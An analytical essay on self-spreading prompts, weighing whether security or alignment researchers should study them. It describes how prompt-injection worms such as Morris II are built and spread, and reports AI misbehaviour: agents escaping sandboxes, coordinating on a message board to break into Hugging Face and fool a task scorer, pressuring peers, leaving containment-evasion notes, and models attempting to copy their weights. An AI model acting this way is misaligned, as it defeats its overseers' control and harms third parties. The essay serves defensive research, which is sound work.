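# Self-spreading prompts: how to divide the research between AI security and AI alignment

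## Self-spreading prompts and the question of who should study them

A self-spreading prompt is text that leads an AI agent reading it to reproduce it where other agents will read it. It usually also carries a payload, which is whatever else its author wants each agent to do, such as leak private data or add a link to a fraudulent website. AI laboratories, funders and individual researchers must decide whether to put any of their limited researcher-years into this problem, which would leave fewer for detecting deception in models or studying how training shapes models' goals.

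There is a respectable case for alignment researchers leaving self-spreading prompts to security engineers. Security engineers have fought worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, since at least the Morris worm of 1988, and a worm made of prose may be one more thing for them to filter and block. The case for alignment researchers working on these prompts is that they spread only when a model does what a stranger's text asks instead of what its user wants, and getting models to do what their users want is what alignment researchers work on. Choosing between these positions requires knowing how the prompts work, when they would spread, and how useful another researcher would be here compared with elsewhere.

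### What an agent reads

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model's output to choose its next step, such as opening a file, running a search or sending an email. The functions the model can call are its tools. The model's context is everything it receives in one call, typically the developer's instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and any documents the program has fetched. Only some agents wait for a person to approve each action.

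A model retains nothing between sessions, so developers give agents a memory outside the model. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program keeps past documents in a database, looks up the ones most similar to the current task, and places them in the context. Another is the persistent file, a text file that the agent can edit and that the program loads again in later sessions. It might hold a list of memories or a description of the agent's identity. With either method, text that was saved once can return to the context weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

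All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give the labels weight, but the model still has to distinguish instructions from other material, and it can get this wrong. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this error by placing instructions in an email, a file or a web page, and the agent follows them although its user never gave them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing and gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the night's emails. One of the emails contains an injection, and the agent looks up the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers use the technique on a significant scale, but it expected them to put a lot of effort into it, and it described making models robust against such attacks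 as a hard, open problem.

### From injection to worm

An ordinary injection stops with the agent that reads it, but a self-spreading prompt also has to reach other agents. First, a program has to place the text in a model's context. An email containing the prompt does nothing if the program never fetches it. The model then has to follow the text and reproduce it in its output, completely enough to work a second time. The program has to put that output somewhere other agents will look, such as an outgoing message, a shared document or a forum post. When another agent reads it, the cycle repeats. If the first agent also writes the text into one of its own persistent files, it reads the prompt again at every session, which gives the prompt many more chances to spread.

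Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, give the loop a compact definition. Write G for the model, x for the prompt, w and y for the innocent text around it, and ‖ for joining texts end to end. A prompt is self-replicating if

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

so that the model's output contains the prompt again, and can therefore serve as the next model's input. An ordinary prompt is an instruction that produces data. This one is an instruction that produces an instruction, and Cohen and colleagues point to the family resemblance with SQL injection and buffer overflows, two old kinds of attack in which a computer mistakes data for code. In a later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues divide x into three parts: a passage that gets the model to put the rest above its other instructions, a request to copy, and a request for the payload. They consider only the first part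 difficult to write.

The comparison with SQL injection supports the security engineers, though not decisively. Programmers can largely stop SQL injection by sending a database its commands and its data through separate channels. A language model has no such separation built in, because useful agents must read other people's text and let it influence what they do.

### Morris II

The standard early example is Morris II, which Cohen and colleagues presented in early 2024 and named after the 1988 worm. They wrote an email program with an AI assistant and attacked it in two ways. In the first attack, the attacker sends a text email, which the victim's assistant stores in a RAG database with the rest of the victim's mail. The prompt stays inactive until a later message is similar enough to the poisoned email for the program to retrieve it. The model then drafts a reply containing private details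 from the victim's other emails and a copy of the prompt, and the recipient's assistant stores that reply. In the second attack, the prompt is inside an image, and the model's output causes the program to forward the message immediately. Neither attack requires anyone to click on anything. The models were GPT-4, Gemini Pro and LLaVA, an open model that can process images.

In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the worm "a natural extension of prompt injection", though he also found it neat to see one working. If he is right that self-spreading adds so little to ordinary prompt injection, it is hard to see why it should have its own research programme.

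The later version of the paper has better measurements. Cohen and colleagues randomly chose 20 employees from the public emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave each employee an assistant with a database of 100 of that person's emails plus the poisoned one. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then wrote 1,000 emails from a bare subject line, 1,000 by filling out a short draft, and 1,000 in reply to a message. In the main result, about one in five of the replies and filled-out drafts leaked something private and carried the prompt onward when the program fetched 20 emails for the context. Cohen and colleagues counted a copy only if it matched the original word for word, so the true rate of working copies may be somewhat higher.

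The attack did worse when the program wrote an email from only a subject line. The poisoned email opened with a paragraph about Enron, and the subject lines seldom mentioned the company, so the program was less likely to fetch it. Retrieval limited the spread throughout. In a test where the program fetched 70% of the database, it retrieved the email with the Enron paragraph 77% of the time and one with a generic friendly opening only 19.5% of the time. The rate of spread therefore depended heavily on retrieval software that does not check whether an instruction is legitimate. Swapping the component that measures similarity also changed the retrieval rate considerably, even though the model stayed the same.

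In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues measured how long the prompt survives repeated copying by passing it along 50 chains of 20 employees each. Copying and leaking together succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, after which the rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the context held. Among other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was down to 64% at the last hop. These models date from 2024, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The test also put the poisoned email into the context at every hop, so it measured how faithfully a model copies the text once it is in the context, but not how often the email would get there.

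Morris II has weaknesses as a weapon. The model controls only what an email contains, while the program determines where it goes, so the private data reaches the victim's correspondents but never the attacker. A person who reads a draft before sending it can see the leaked material, even if the attacker has hidden the prompt. The copying also makes infected drafts easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each draft with the emails in the context and warns the user when the two overlap too much. On their own test data, it flagged every infected draft and about one in 66 harmless ones. They did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. On a second collection of emails, it separated infected from harmless drafts less cleanly, scoring from 0.79 to 0.97 depending on the measure of overlap, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

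All of this took place in a laboratory. For the first version, Cohen and colleagues used virtual machines on their own laptops and their own emails. In both versions, they avoided testing on existing products so as not to release a worm, and they reported the findings to OpenAI and Google. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one has spread on public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026), which presents a more recent experiment on autonomous agents, places Morris II among the "toy sandboxes".

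### When a prompt spreads

One in five sounds like a rate of spread, but it is only the chance that a single outgoing email carries the prompt. Whether an outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. For self-spreading prompts one can write it as a product:

R = c × a × q

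Here c is the number of copies an infected agent sends before somebody cleans it, a is the share of those copies that are read by an agent able to pass them on, and q is the chance that such an agent does so.

Morris II can illustrate this, though every number below except the one in five is invented. Suppose an assistant writes 20 emails before its owner notices and clears the database. About one in five of them carry the prompt, so c is 4. Suppose also that a newly infected assistant nearly always passes the prompt on, so q is 0.9. R then depends on a, the share of recipients who use an assistant of the same vulnerable kind. If a is 0.1, R is 0.36. If a is 0.25, R is 0.9. If a is 0.5, R is 1.8, and the prompt spreads until it runs short of new assistants or somebody intervenes. The Enron experiment could not measure a, because Cohen and colleagues gave every employee the same assistant.

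When R is below 1 the outbreak dies out, and its average size is easy to work out. The first infected agent infects R others on average, those infect R² between them, the next round brings R³, and the sum 1 + R + R² + R³ + … comes to

1/(1 − R)

infections in all, the first one included. With R at 0.36 that is about 1.6, and with R at 0.9 it is 10. At 0.99 it would be 100. Small improvements are thus worth a great deal near the threshold and rather little far below it: bringing R from 0.99 down to 0.9 prevents 90 infections out of 100, while bringing it from 0.4 down to 0.3 hardly matters.

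A defence that works half the time is poor protection against an ordinary injection aimed at one person's bank statements, but it can be enough to stop an outbreak. Halving q lowers an R of 1.8 to 0.9, so an outbreak that would have grown dies out after about ten infections. Cutting any of the three factors by the same proportion has the same effect on R. Faster cleaning and limits on sending lower c, and filters on incoming text lower a. Both architecture-level and model-level defences lower q. Architecture-level defences are limits built into the software around the model, such as permissions or checks on files, while model-level defences train or instruct the model itself not to follow or repeat injected text.

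The formula is crude. It uses averages, but a few agents with very many contacts, such as one that writes to a mailing list, can sustain an outbreak that would die out among typical agents. It also treats the factors as fixed, although attackers will rewrite a prompt that has stopped working. Still, it shows which quantities someone would have to measure before claiming that a self-spreading prompt is dangerous, and Morris II provides only some of them.

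### The two communities

Security engineering is the practice of protecting systems against adversaries. Security engineers assume that someone is looking for a way in, and they usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what access and why. They then restrict what each program can access, attack their own systems before others do, patch the weaknesses they find and respond to breaches. They work for software companies, banks, specialist security firms, government agencies and universities. They can measure success in fairly concrete terms, such as the share of attacks that get through, the time a breach goes unnoticed or the number of false alarms. The Morris II filter, with its catch rate and its one false alarm in 66, is typical in this respect.

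Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. These failures can occur without an attacker, since a model might pick up an unwanted aim during training and act on it in a setting that nobody has tampered with. Researchers change how developers train models, design tests to reveal misbehaviour, examine the computations inside a model, and look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. Most of them work at AI companies, non-profit research groups, universities and a few government institutes. What counts as success is less settled. A model that misbehaves less often in tests is presumably better, but researchers want to know whether it also behaves well in situations the tests did not cover, including those with signs that nobody is monitoring it.

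Alignment researchers already worry about another form of self-copying, in which an AI system copies its own weights to other machines, because such a system would be hard to switch off. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes self-replication started by a person from self-replication an agent starts on its own initiative.

Many people work in both communities, and the two are hard to separate on prompt injection. OpenAI publishes its account of the problem under "Security", but the first defence it lists is safety training, including research on teaching models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. The rest of the list is automated monitors, sandboxing (running the agent's code where it can do little damage), user confirmation before sensitive steps, thousands of hours of attacks by its own and outside testers, and rewards for outsiders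 who report flaws. The first defence could be an alignment researcher's project, while most of the others would be familiar to a security engineer of twenty years ago. Leaving the problem to security would therefore still involve people who train models. The open question is whether people mainly interested in alignment should add to what teams like OpenAI's already do.

### What one more researcher adds

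There is a standard way to put a value on extra effort. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed it from about 2013 to help choose causes for philanthropy. Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, judged each cause by its importance, its tractability and how crowded it was, and admitted that he could assess all three only at low resolution. Late in 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave the factors a quantitative form. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, states them as quotients:

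- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. If 50 people work on a problem and doubling the effort would solve a tenth of what remains, one more person increases the effort by 2% and so solves roughly 0.2% of what remains. Whether that is worth a career depends on how bad the problem is.

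Neglectedness matters because the first people to enter a field take the best opportunities, so returns diminish as more people join. Cotton-Barratt suggests that returns are often roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort produces roughly the same amount of progress. If so, the 51st researcher adds about ten times as much as the 501st. A crowded field can still be worth entering. Coefficient Giving, the funder that grew out of Karnofsky's project, does not require a cause to be neglected if it is important enough.

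The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. This warning applies to self-spreading prompts, which are a narrow slice of prompt injection. If we count only the people who study self-spread specifically, the field looks almost empty, but much of the general work on prompt injection will slow self-spreading prompts too. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and lowers the problem's tractability score instead, because others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. Indirect effort can be counted differently, as long as the definition of the problem stays the same for scale, neglectedness and tractability.

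Cotton-Barratt observes that people are likely to solve a solvable research problem eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. If security engineers would eventually contain self-spreading prompts on their own, an alignment researcher who joins them helps them do it sooner. The value of that help depends on how much harm the prompts would have done in the time saved.

Finally, the formula gives the value of an extra person regardless of who that person is. Where two groups could do the same work, one must also consider comparative advantage, meaning which group gives up less by taking it on. 80,000 Hours also advises this for people who coordinate with one another.

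## When a self-spreading prompt is a security failure and when it is an alignment failure

Whether security or alignment researchers give up less by working on self-spreading prompts depends partly on what goes wrong when one spreads. It is a security failure if an outsider turns the agent against its user, and an alignment failure if the agent's own dispositions cause the spread or make it more likely. These dispositions can be goals or simpler habits left by training, such as writing notes to whoever comes next.

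Anthropic's work on misbehaving agents makes a related distinction between harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, where it pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. An agent infected by an email worm fits neither description, because it complies with a request from someone other than its user.

### Two tests

Two questions help considerably in telling security failures from alignment failures. Neither comes from the literature, where few people have tried to make this distinction for self-spreading text.

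The source test is whether the spread would stop if the agent could perfectly tell its user's instructions from other text, as if every passage carried an infallible label showing who wrote it. The agent is otherwise unchanged. If we also assumed that it obeyed only its user, we would be assuming an aligned agent, and the answer would always be yes. The prompt spread because the agent was confused about its source if the agent leaves it alone once it is labeled, and for some other reason if the agent reads the label and passes the prompt on anyway.

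The attacker test is whether the spread would stop if no outsider wished harm. Security engineers' threat models help little when nobody wants the prompt to spread, unless the agent itself counts as the adversary.

A self-spreading prompt points to a security failure if someone meant harm and the agent took the text for an order, and to an alignment failure if neither is true. Some cases are mixed. A line such as "include this notice in everything you write" might travel from document to document because agents take it for an order, though nobody means any harm. An attacker might also write something that an agent recognises as a stranger's text but passes on because it agrees with it. Personas that spread through human users are a separate matter, because people pass them on.

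### An attacker's worm

For Morris II, the answer to both questions is yes. An assistant that knew the poisoned email was only an email would have no reason to copy part of it into its replies, and without an attacker there would be no poisoned email.

The same is true of a more recent worm that Håkon Måløy built for Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant (Willison, 2026). The attacker hides instructions in a document that somebody later uses as source material. Copilot may treat them as part of the user's request, alter the draft accordingly and copy the hidden text into it. The draft can then infect other documents without the attacker's original. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before the worm became public, but at the end of July 2026 it still had no mitigation that covered the whole class of attack.

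Labels are imperfect, however, and models use them poorly. Willison also summarises work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that a passage's style can outweigh its label when a model decides whose words it is reading. When they added text in the clipped style of a model's private reasoning to a user's request, models such as gpt-oss-20b could treat it as their own conclusion and act against their safety training. This is a security failure, but fixing it requires changes to how models are trained.

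The attacker can also be an AI agent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber evaluations with access to the live internet and without the developers' cyber safeguards, and some of the agents targeted real people and organisations. One of them, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, hid an injection in a bug report, aimed at other people's coding agents. Willison's account doesn't suggest that this text could copy itself, but the case shows that the tests for security and alignment failures apply to each agent separately. A coding agent that followed the injected instructions would suffer a security failure, while the agent that wrote them had already misbehaved on its own.

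### Instructions a model wrote to itself

When a long task fills an agent's context, the program has the model summarise the work so far and carries on from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour in its models. One report, which Willison quotes at length, concerns a model in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. While adding a feature to a web service, the model summarised its progress and then appended "additional instructions" saying that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots, did not answer to corporations or governments, and was the user's equal.

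The model went back to work without mentioning the new paragraph, a later summary left it out, and OpenAI saw no change in behaviour. OpenAI observed the phenomenon extremely rarely, and not in the training run that produced the final version of its Astra model.

No outsider was involved, so the answer to the attacker test is no. The source test is harder to apply because the model both wrote the text and read it. Perfect labels would not have stopped the model from writing the text, since nothing in the quoted account suggests that a stranger's text prompted it, but they might have helped when the model read it. After compaction, the user's request, the record of the work and anything the model has added appear in one summary in the model's own words, so the model can't be sure which parts came from the user.

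A self-spreading prompt may be more dangerous when it appears in a model's own words. Willison describes an attack in which researchers planted instructions in a model's private reasoning and fed that reasoning to another model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way. The companies have since blocked this attack, but models may also be somewhat more likely to follow instructions in a summary written by a model.

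Still, this was not a self-spreading prompt. The paragraph contained no request to copy it, and it got no further than a later stage of the same agent's work. Nor does it show that the model wanted to be free. The wording resembles the jailbreaks that people have pasted into chatbots for years, and a model trained on many of them may have produced another. It is an alignment failure in the modest sense that training left a tendency nobody asked for. It is interesting because the model itself put unwanted instructions where an agent would read them, which took an attacker in Morris II.

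### Mallen's memetic spread

Alex Mallen had described in 2025 how a step like this could lead to something much worse. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* presents his threat model, in which a disposition that is rare among a model's instances becomes common, or stronger, through long-term memory. He imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Most of the time it does nothing worse than a small, pointless kindness to other instances, but occasionally it writes a striking note about the matter in a memory bank that humans cannot read. Later instances read the note and come to care more, eventually enough to tamper secretly with the training of future models.

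The argument is that an instance that seeks influence to achieve a long-term goal has much to gain by passing that goal on, because later instances that share it will work towards it. An instance that cares only about finishing its current task has no such reason to influence later ones. The values most likely to get passed on are therefore long-term, influence-seeking ones, and Mallen thinks that many of those are dangerous.

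This covers the instance that writes the note but not the ones that read it. They run on the same weights, which mostly do not produce the disposition, so the note has to win them over. The reproduction number from the email example helps here. Let p be the share of instances that arrive at the disposition unaided, and R the average number of later instances that each affected one converts. As long as R is below 1, each unaided case accounts for 1/(1 − R) cases in all, so the affected share comes to about

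p/(1 − R)

If p is one in 10,000 and R is 0.9, the disposition becomes ten times as common, at one in 1,000, but is still rare. It can take over only if R exceeds 1, and Mallen gives no estimate of R.

Mallen next assumes that instances will have a channel for passing on messages. Developers have good reason to provide long-term memory, because an agent that works for months on a large codebase needs to know what earlier instances did and why. The memory might be a store of text or of the model's internal activations, or just the code and chat channels that all instances share. A developer might also retrain the model every few days on recent events, though Mallen notes that an instance cannot easily use this training to pass on a message if people decide which behaviour to reward.

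The last premise is that audits before deployment will miss the result. If the disposition shows up in one run in 10,000, auditors who examine 1,000 runs will miss it about nine times in ten. Even with many more runs, they can't easily reproduce months in which instances wrote notes, read them, acted on some and kept the ones that seemed worth keeping, although they can fill a memory bank with invented notes. A model could therefore pass its audit and later become a consistent schemer, meaning one that hides its aims from its developer while pursuing them.

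Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a clear no on both questions. There is no attacker, and labels showing where a note came from would help only if a later instance mistook the note for an order. The instance may know that the note came from another instance, not from its user, and still be persuaded by it.

Security engineers would nevertheless recognize several of the remedies. Mallen suggests deleting memories periodically, keeping several separate memory banks, and having a copy of the model without access to the memories monitor the other copies. He also suggests repeating the audits during deployment and asking the model whether its memory shows signs of trouble, although a model that agrees with a harmful note might not report it. Unless developers have retrained the model on what it wrote, clearing its memory returns it to its initial state, because its weights are still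 the ones that passed the audit.

Mallen himself called the risk speculative. When he wrote, nobody had seen a clear, concrete example, and it was unclear in which kind of memory the values would spread. There is also a case for expecting shared memory to fill up with shortcuts and ways of cheating well before it fills up with long-term schemes. Notes survive when they prove useful, and a trick that helps with today's task can prove useful many times before a long-term scheme has had any effect. The counterargument is that an instance's work persists after deployment in a way that it seldom does in training, so thinking about later instances becomes more natural. Argument alone won't settle this dispute, because it is partly about the psychology of models with kinds of memory that do not exist yet.

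Some evidence has appeared since. The self-written summary instructions show an instance writing such a note, but not a later instance acting on it. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* discusses a Reuters report of an agent that left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself, which might mean other instances or only the same agent later in its task. The most substantial evidence comes from OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

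### The message board

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board inside shared software and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

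All of these agents belonged to OpenAI, so the answer to the attacker test is again no. The answer to the source test depends on why the agents joined. The board's text may have persuaded them, or they may have had the same task and reached the same conclusion on their own.

Much of the record favours the shared task as the explanation. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest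 hour, with more than one tag allowed. Of these, 97 were tagged as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or a place in a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues did not check the tags closely, but the gap between 97 and 25 is wide enough to allow for some errors.

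Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of copying when the agents are so alike. On 9 July one agent set up a mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at a third mailbox and decided to adopt the convention, which is the earliest clear case of imitation. Without the transcripts, these events would look like one idea passing from agent to agent.

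The timing of the attack is harder to explain without the board. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the active agents were taking part. Then one agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and posted the result, and participation rose above 90%. Hundreds of agents did not each decide independently to drop their other projects in the same few hours. But a post can spread news without persuading anyone, because an agent that already wants information about the scorer only needs to learn that it can now read the files.

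Individual cases offer evidence of a stronger effect, in which text moves an agent from reluctance to action. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only its assigned target. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues found recruiters who pressed other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that its own chance of a good score was already gone, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent appears to have complied. The recruiters' experiments served the wider effort to fool the scorer, not the attack itself.

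Agents also passed work along. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and its recipients often handed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. This is the closest thing in the record to a self-spreading prompt, but the resemblance is weak because the agents relayed a purpose and rewrote the text. They seldom needed to copy a message to spread it, because it stayed on the board, where hundreds of agents could read it. A formula that counts copies would miss most of this influence.

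Determining whether persuasion or a shared task explains the agents' behavior would require an experiment. It could give similar agents the same tasks and show some of them the whole board, some only the news that the attack worked, and some nothing. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because they had no access to the main model. They also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, and warned that Sol may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

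OpenAI accidentally tested whether erasing agents' messages would stop them communicating. Agents had built an earlier board in May, when one of them left a note asking others to upload a file it lacked. On 6 July, while repairing the shared software, OpenAI erased everything on that board. It restarted the evaluations the next day, and within about 24 hours agents were communicating again by new means. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had already begun. If the habit had depended only on the text, erasing the text should have ended it. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents had been trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training on tasks where agents are supposed to cooperate. Using its monitors, OpenAI also found that severe cases of unauthorised communication became more common over the course of a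 training run that contributed to the model.

So for most agents, the answer to the source test is no. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and one noted that its user had authorised only the target server, so labels would have given them no new information. A label might have changed the behaviour of an agent that mistook a peer's "GO" for permission. Wijk and colleagues also thought that some agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions.

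The incident partly supports Mallen's threat model. Agents did use shared text to influence others, and one agent that was running low on budget influenced its successor by handing over its notes. But the willingness to cheat was not rare to begin with. Only the tactic of joining the attack on Hugging Face went from rare to common, and it served an aim that most of the agents already had. This fits the prediction that shortcuts will spread before schemes do.

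### Who should work on which case

| Case | Would perfect labels stop it? | Would it stop if no outsider wished harm? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's worm | Yes | Yes | Security |
| Self-written summary instructions | Not the writing, perhaps the effect | No | Alignment |
| Memetic spread | Mostly not | No | Alignment |
| Hugging Face message board | For a few agents | No | Mainly alignment |

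Security engineers should lead on the attacker's worm because they know how to keep a stranger's text away from an agent and how to limit what the agent can do after reading it. They can ask people who train models to help with the part that concerns labels.

The same methods do not work well for summaries and memories. File integrity checks catch unauthorized changes, but an agent is authorized to edit its own memory. A filter on incoming text has no suspicious sender to look for when the agent itself wrote a self-spreading note. The problem is the note's content and the tendency that produced it, so studying when models write such notes, and when other instances act on them, is alignment research. Security engineers can still limit the damage by clearing memories or keeping them separate.

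The Hugging Face case needs both groups, and OpenAI's response includes both kinds of work. It is isolating its test environments more strictly and requiring monitors that read the agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. These measures might well have prevented the attack, but how quickly the agents rebuilt the board suggests that containment does not remove the underlying habit. OpenAI is therefore also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

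The tests leave the most unresolved for that last item. They divide text into the user's instructions and everything else, but agents that work together have to accept some requests from one another, and developers train them to do so. Deciding which peers may assign work is a question about permissions, and getting a model to respect that decision under pressure is a question about training. Teaching agents to ignore their peers would be too crude, because a peer's objection can be useful. During the incident, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. It dropped the plan after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

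## What self-spreading prompts can teach about AI systems that copy their own weights

An alignment researcher who would leave email worms to security engineers might still study them to learn about a worse problem, weight-level replication, in which an AI system copies its own weights to another machine and starts running there. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. If a copy runs on someone else's machine, the developer can no longer retrain it or switch it off. Spreading a prompt requires much less of a model than copying its weights, so self-spreading prompts may give researchers a chance to practise early.

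This transfer argument needs three premises:

1. AI systems that copy their own weights without permission are a graver danger than self-spreading prompts.
2. The two kinds of spread have important features in common.
3. Studying those features in prompts now is a good way to prepare for weight-level replication.

The claim about danger is easier to accept for severity than for likelihood, because nobody can recall a capable model once it runs on hardware that its developer doesn't control. It is less clear whether a model would try to get there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes capability, whether a system can copy itself, from propensity, whether it tries. Most evidence of propensity comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke it. For example, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had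 trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of control trials. By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

AI companies have also given the risk of autonomous replication lower priority. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once treated a model's ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it as one. OpenAI has moved this risk to a research category that does not delay releases.

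### Borrowed models and copied ones

A self-spreading prompt depends on other people's systems for almost everything it needs. In Morris II, the victim's assistant supplied the model and the computing power, and the victim's email program delivered the copies. The victim can stop this by switching off the assistant or clearing its database. The company that provides the model can protect all its customers at once by training the model to ignore the prompt or by blocking requests that contain it. None of these measures affects an AI system that copies its own weights.

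Personality self-replicators fall between self-spreading prompts and AI systems that copy their own weights. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, became very popular in early 2026. An OpenClaw agent gets its name, character and standing aims from a few small text files, and it usually calls a model that a company runs. To replicate, the agent copies these files to a new server, installs the framework there and starts a second instance. This can be innocent. For example, an owner might tell her agent to copy itself overnight and let it use her account with a hosting company. It becomes a problem when nobody supervises the copies, or when they use scams to pay their running costs. Unlike a self-spreading prompt, a personality self-replicator doesn't have to persuade an existing agent, because it creates a new one.

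The text files that define such an agent come to about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, comes to about one terabyte. Dividing one by the other gives

10¹² / (5 × 10⁴) = 2 × 10⁷

so the weights are 20 million times larger. At 10 megabits per second, a slow home connection, the files take 0.04 seconds to send and the weights take about nine days. The delay depends on the connection, though. At 10 gigabits per second, a speed more typical of data centres, the weights would take about 13 minutes.

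Several groups could shut down a personality self-replicator. The hosting company can close its server once somebody notices it, but a well-behaved copy looks like any other web application that calls a model. The model provider can refuse its requests, though the agent can switch to another provider or to a public model that anyone can run. Payment companies can freeze cards and accounts, but they have less power over cryptocurrency. Security researchers can look for flaws in the framework that would let them disable the agents, at least until someone patches them. Shutting down a copy should be easy if it uses an ordinary host and a credit card, but very difficult if it uses a public model, pays in cryptocurrency and runs on a network of computers with no central operator.

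Personality self-replicators would probably do less harm than escaped frontier models. Much like computer viruses, they could run scams, send phishing messages and spam, and use up other people's computing power. Viruses are expensive and hard to eradicate, though they don't threaten civilisation. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to shut down the malware Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year. Because copying a few text files is so easy, personality self-replicators may well appear before escaped frontier models, and responding to them could be practice for responding to an escaped model.

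### How far weight-level replication has come

AISI built a benchmark, RepliBench, to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself: obtaining resources, getting its weights out, installing itself on new machines and staying there. In the first results, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. In results from later that year, the five best models were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install themselves and keep their access, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer reports that success on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, yet AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

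AISI warns that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not prove that a model could replicate. The benchmark tests the skills separately, while a real replicator has to use them one after another. If an agent passed each of four independent stages 60% of the time, it would pass all four about 13% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made bolder claims. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents running Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two models that anyone can download, could already copy themselves. It also reported that the agents could use this ability to avoid shutdown and to start a chain of copies. A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and others, 2025), claims the first end-to-end test of self-replication,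 in which a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time. However, the agent already had access to the machine that would receive the copy, so the test did not include breaking into one.

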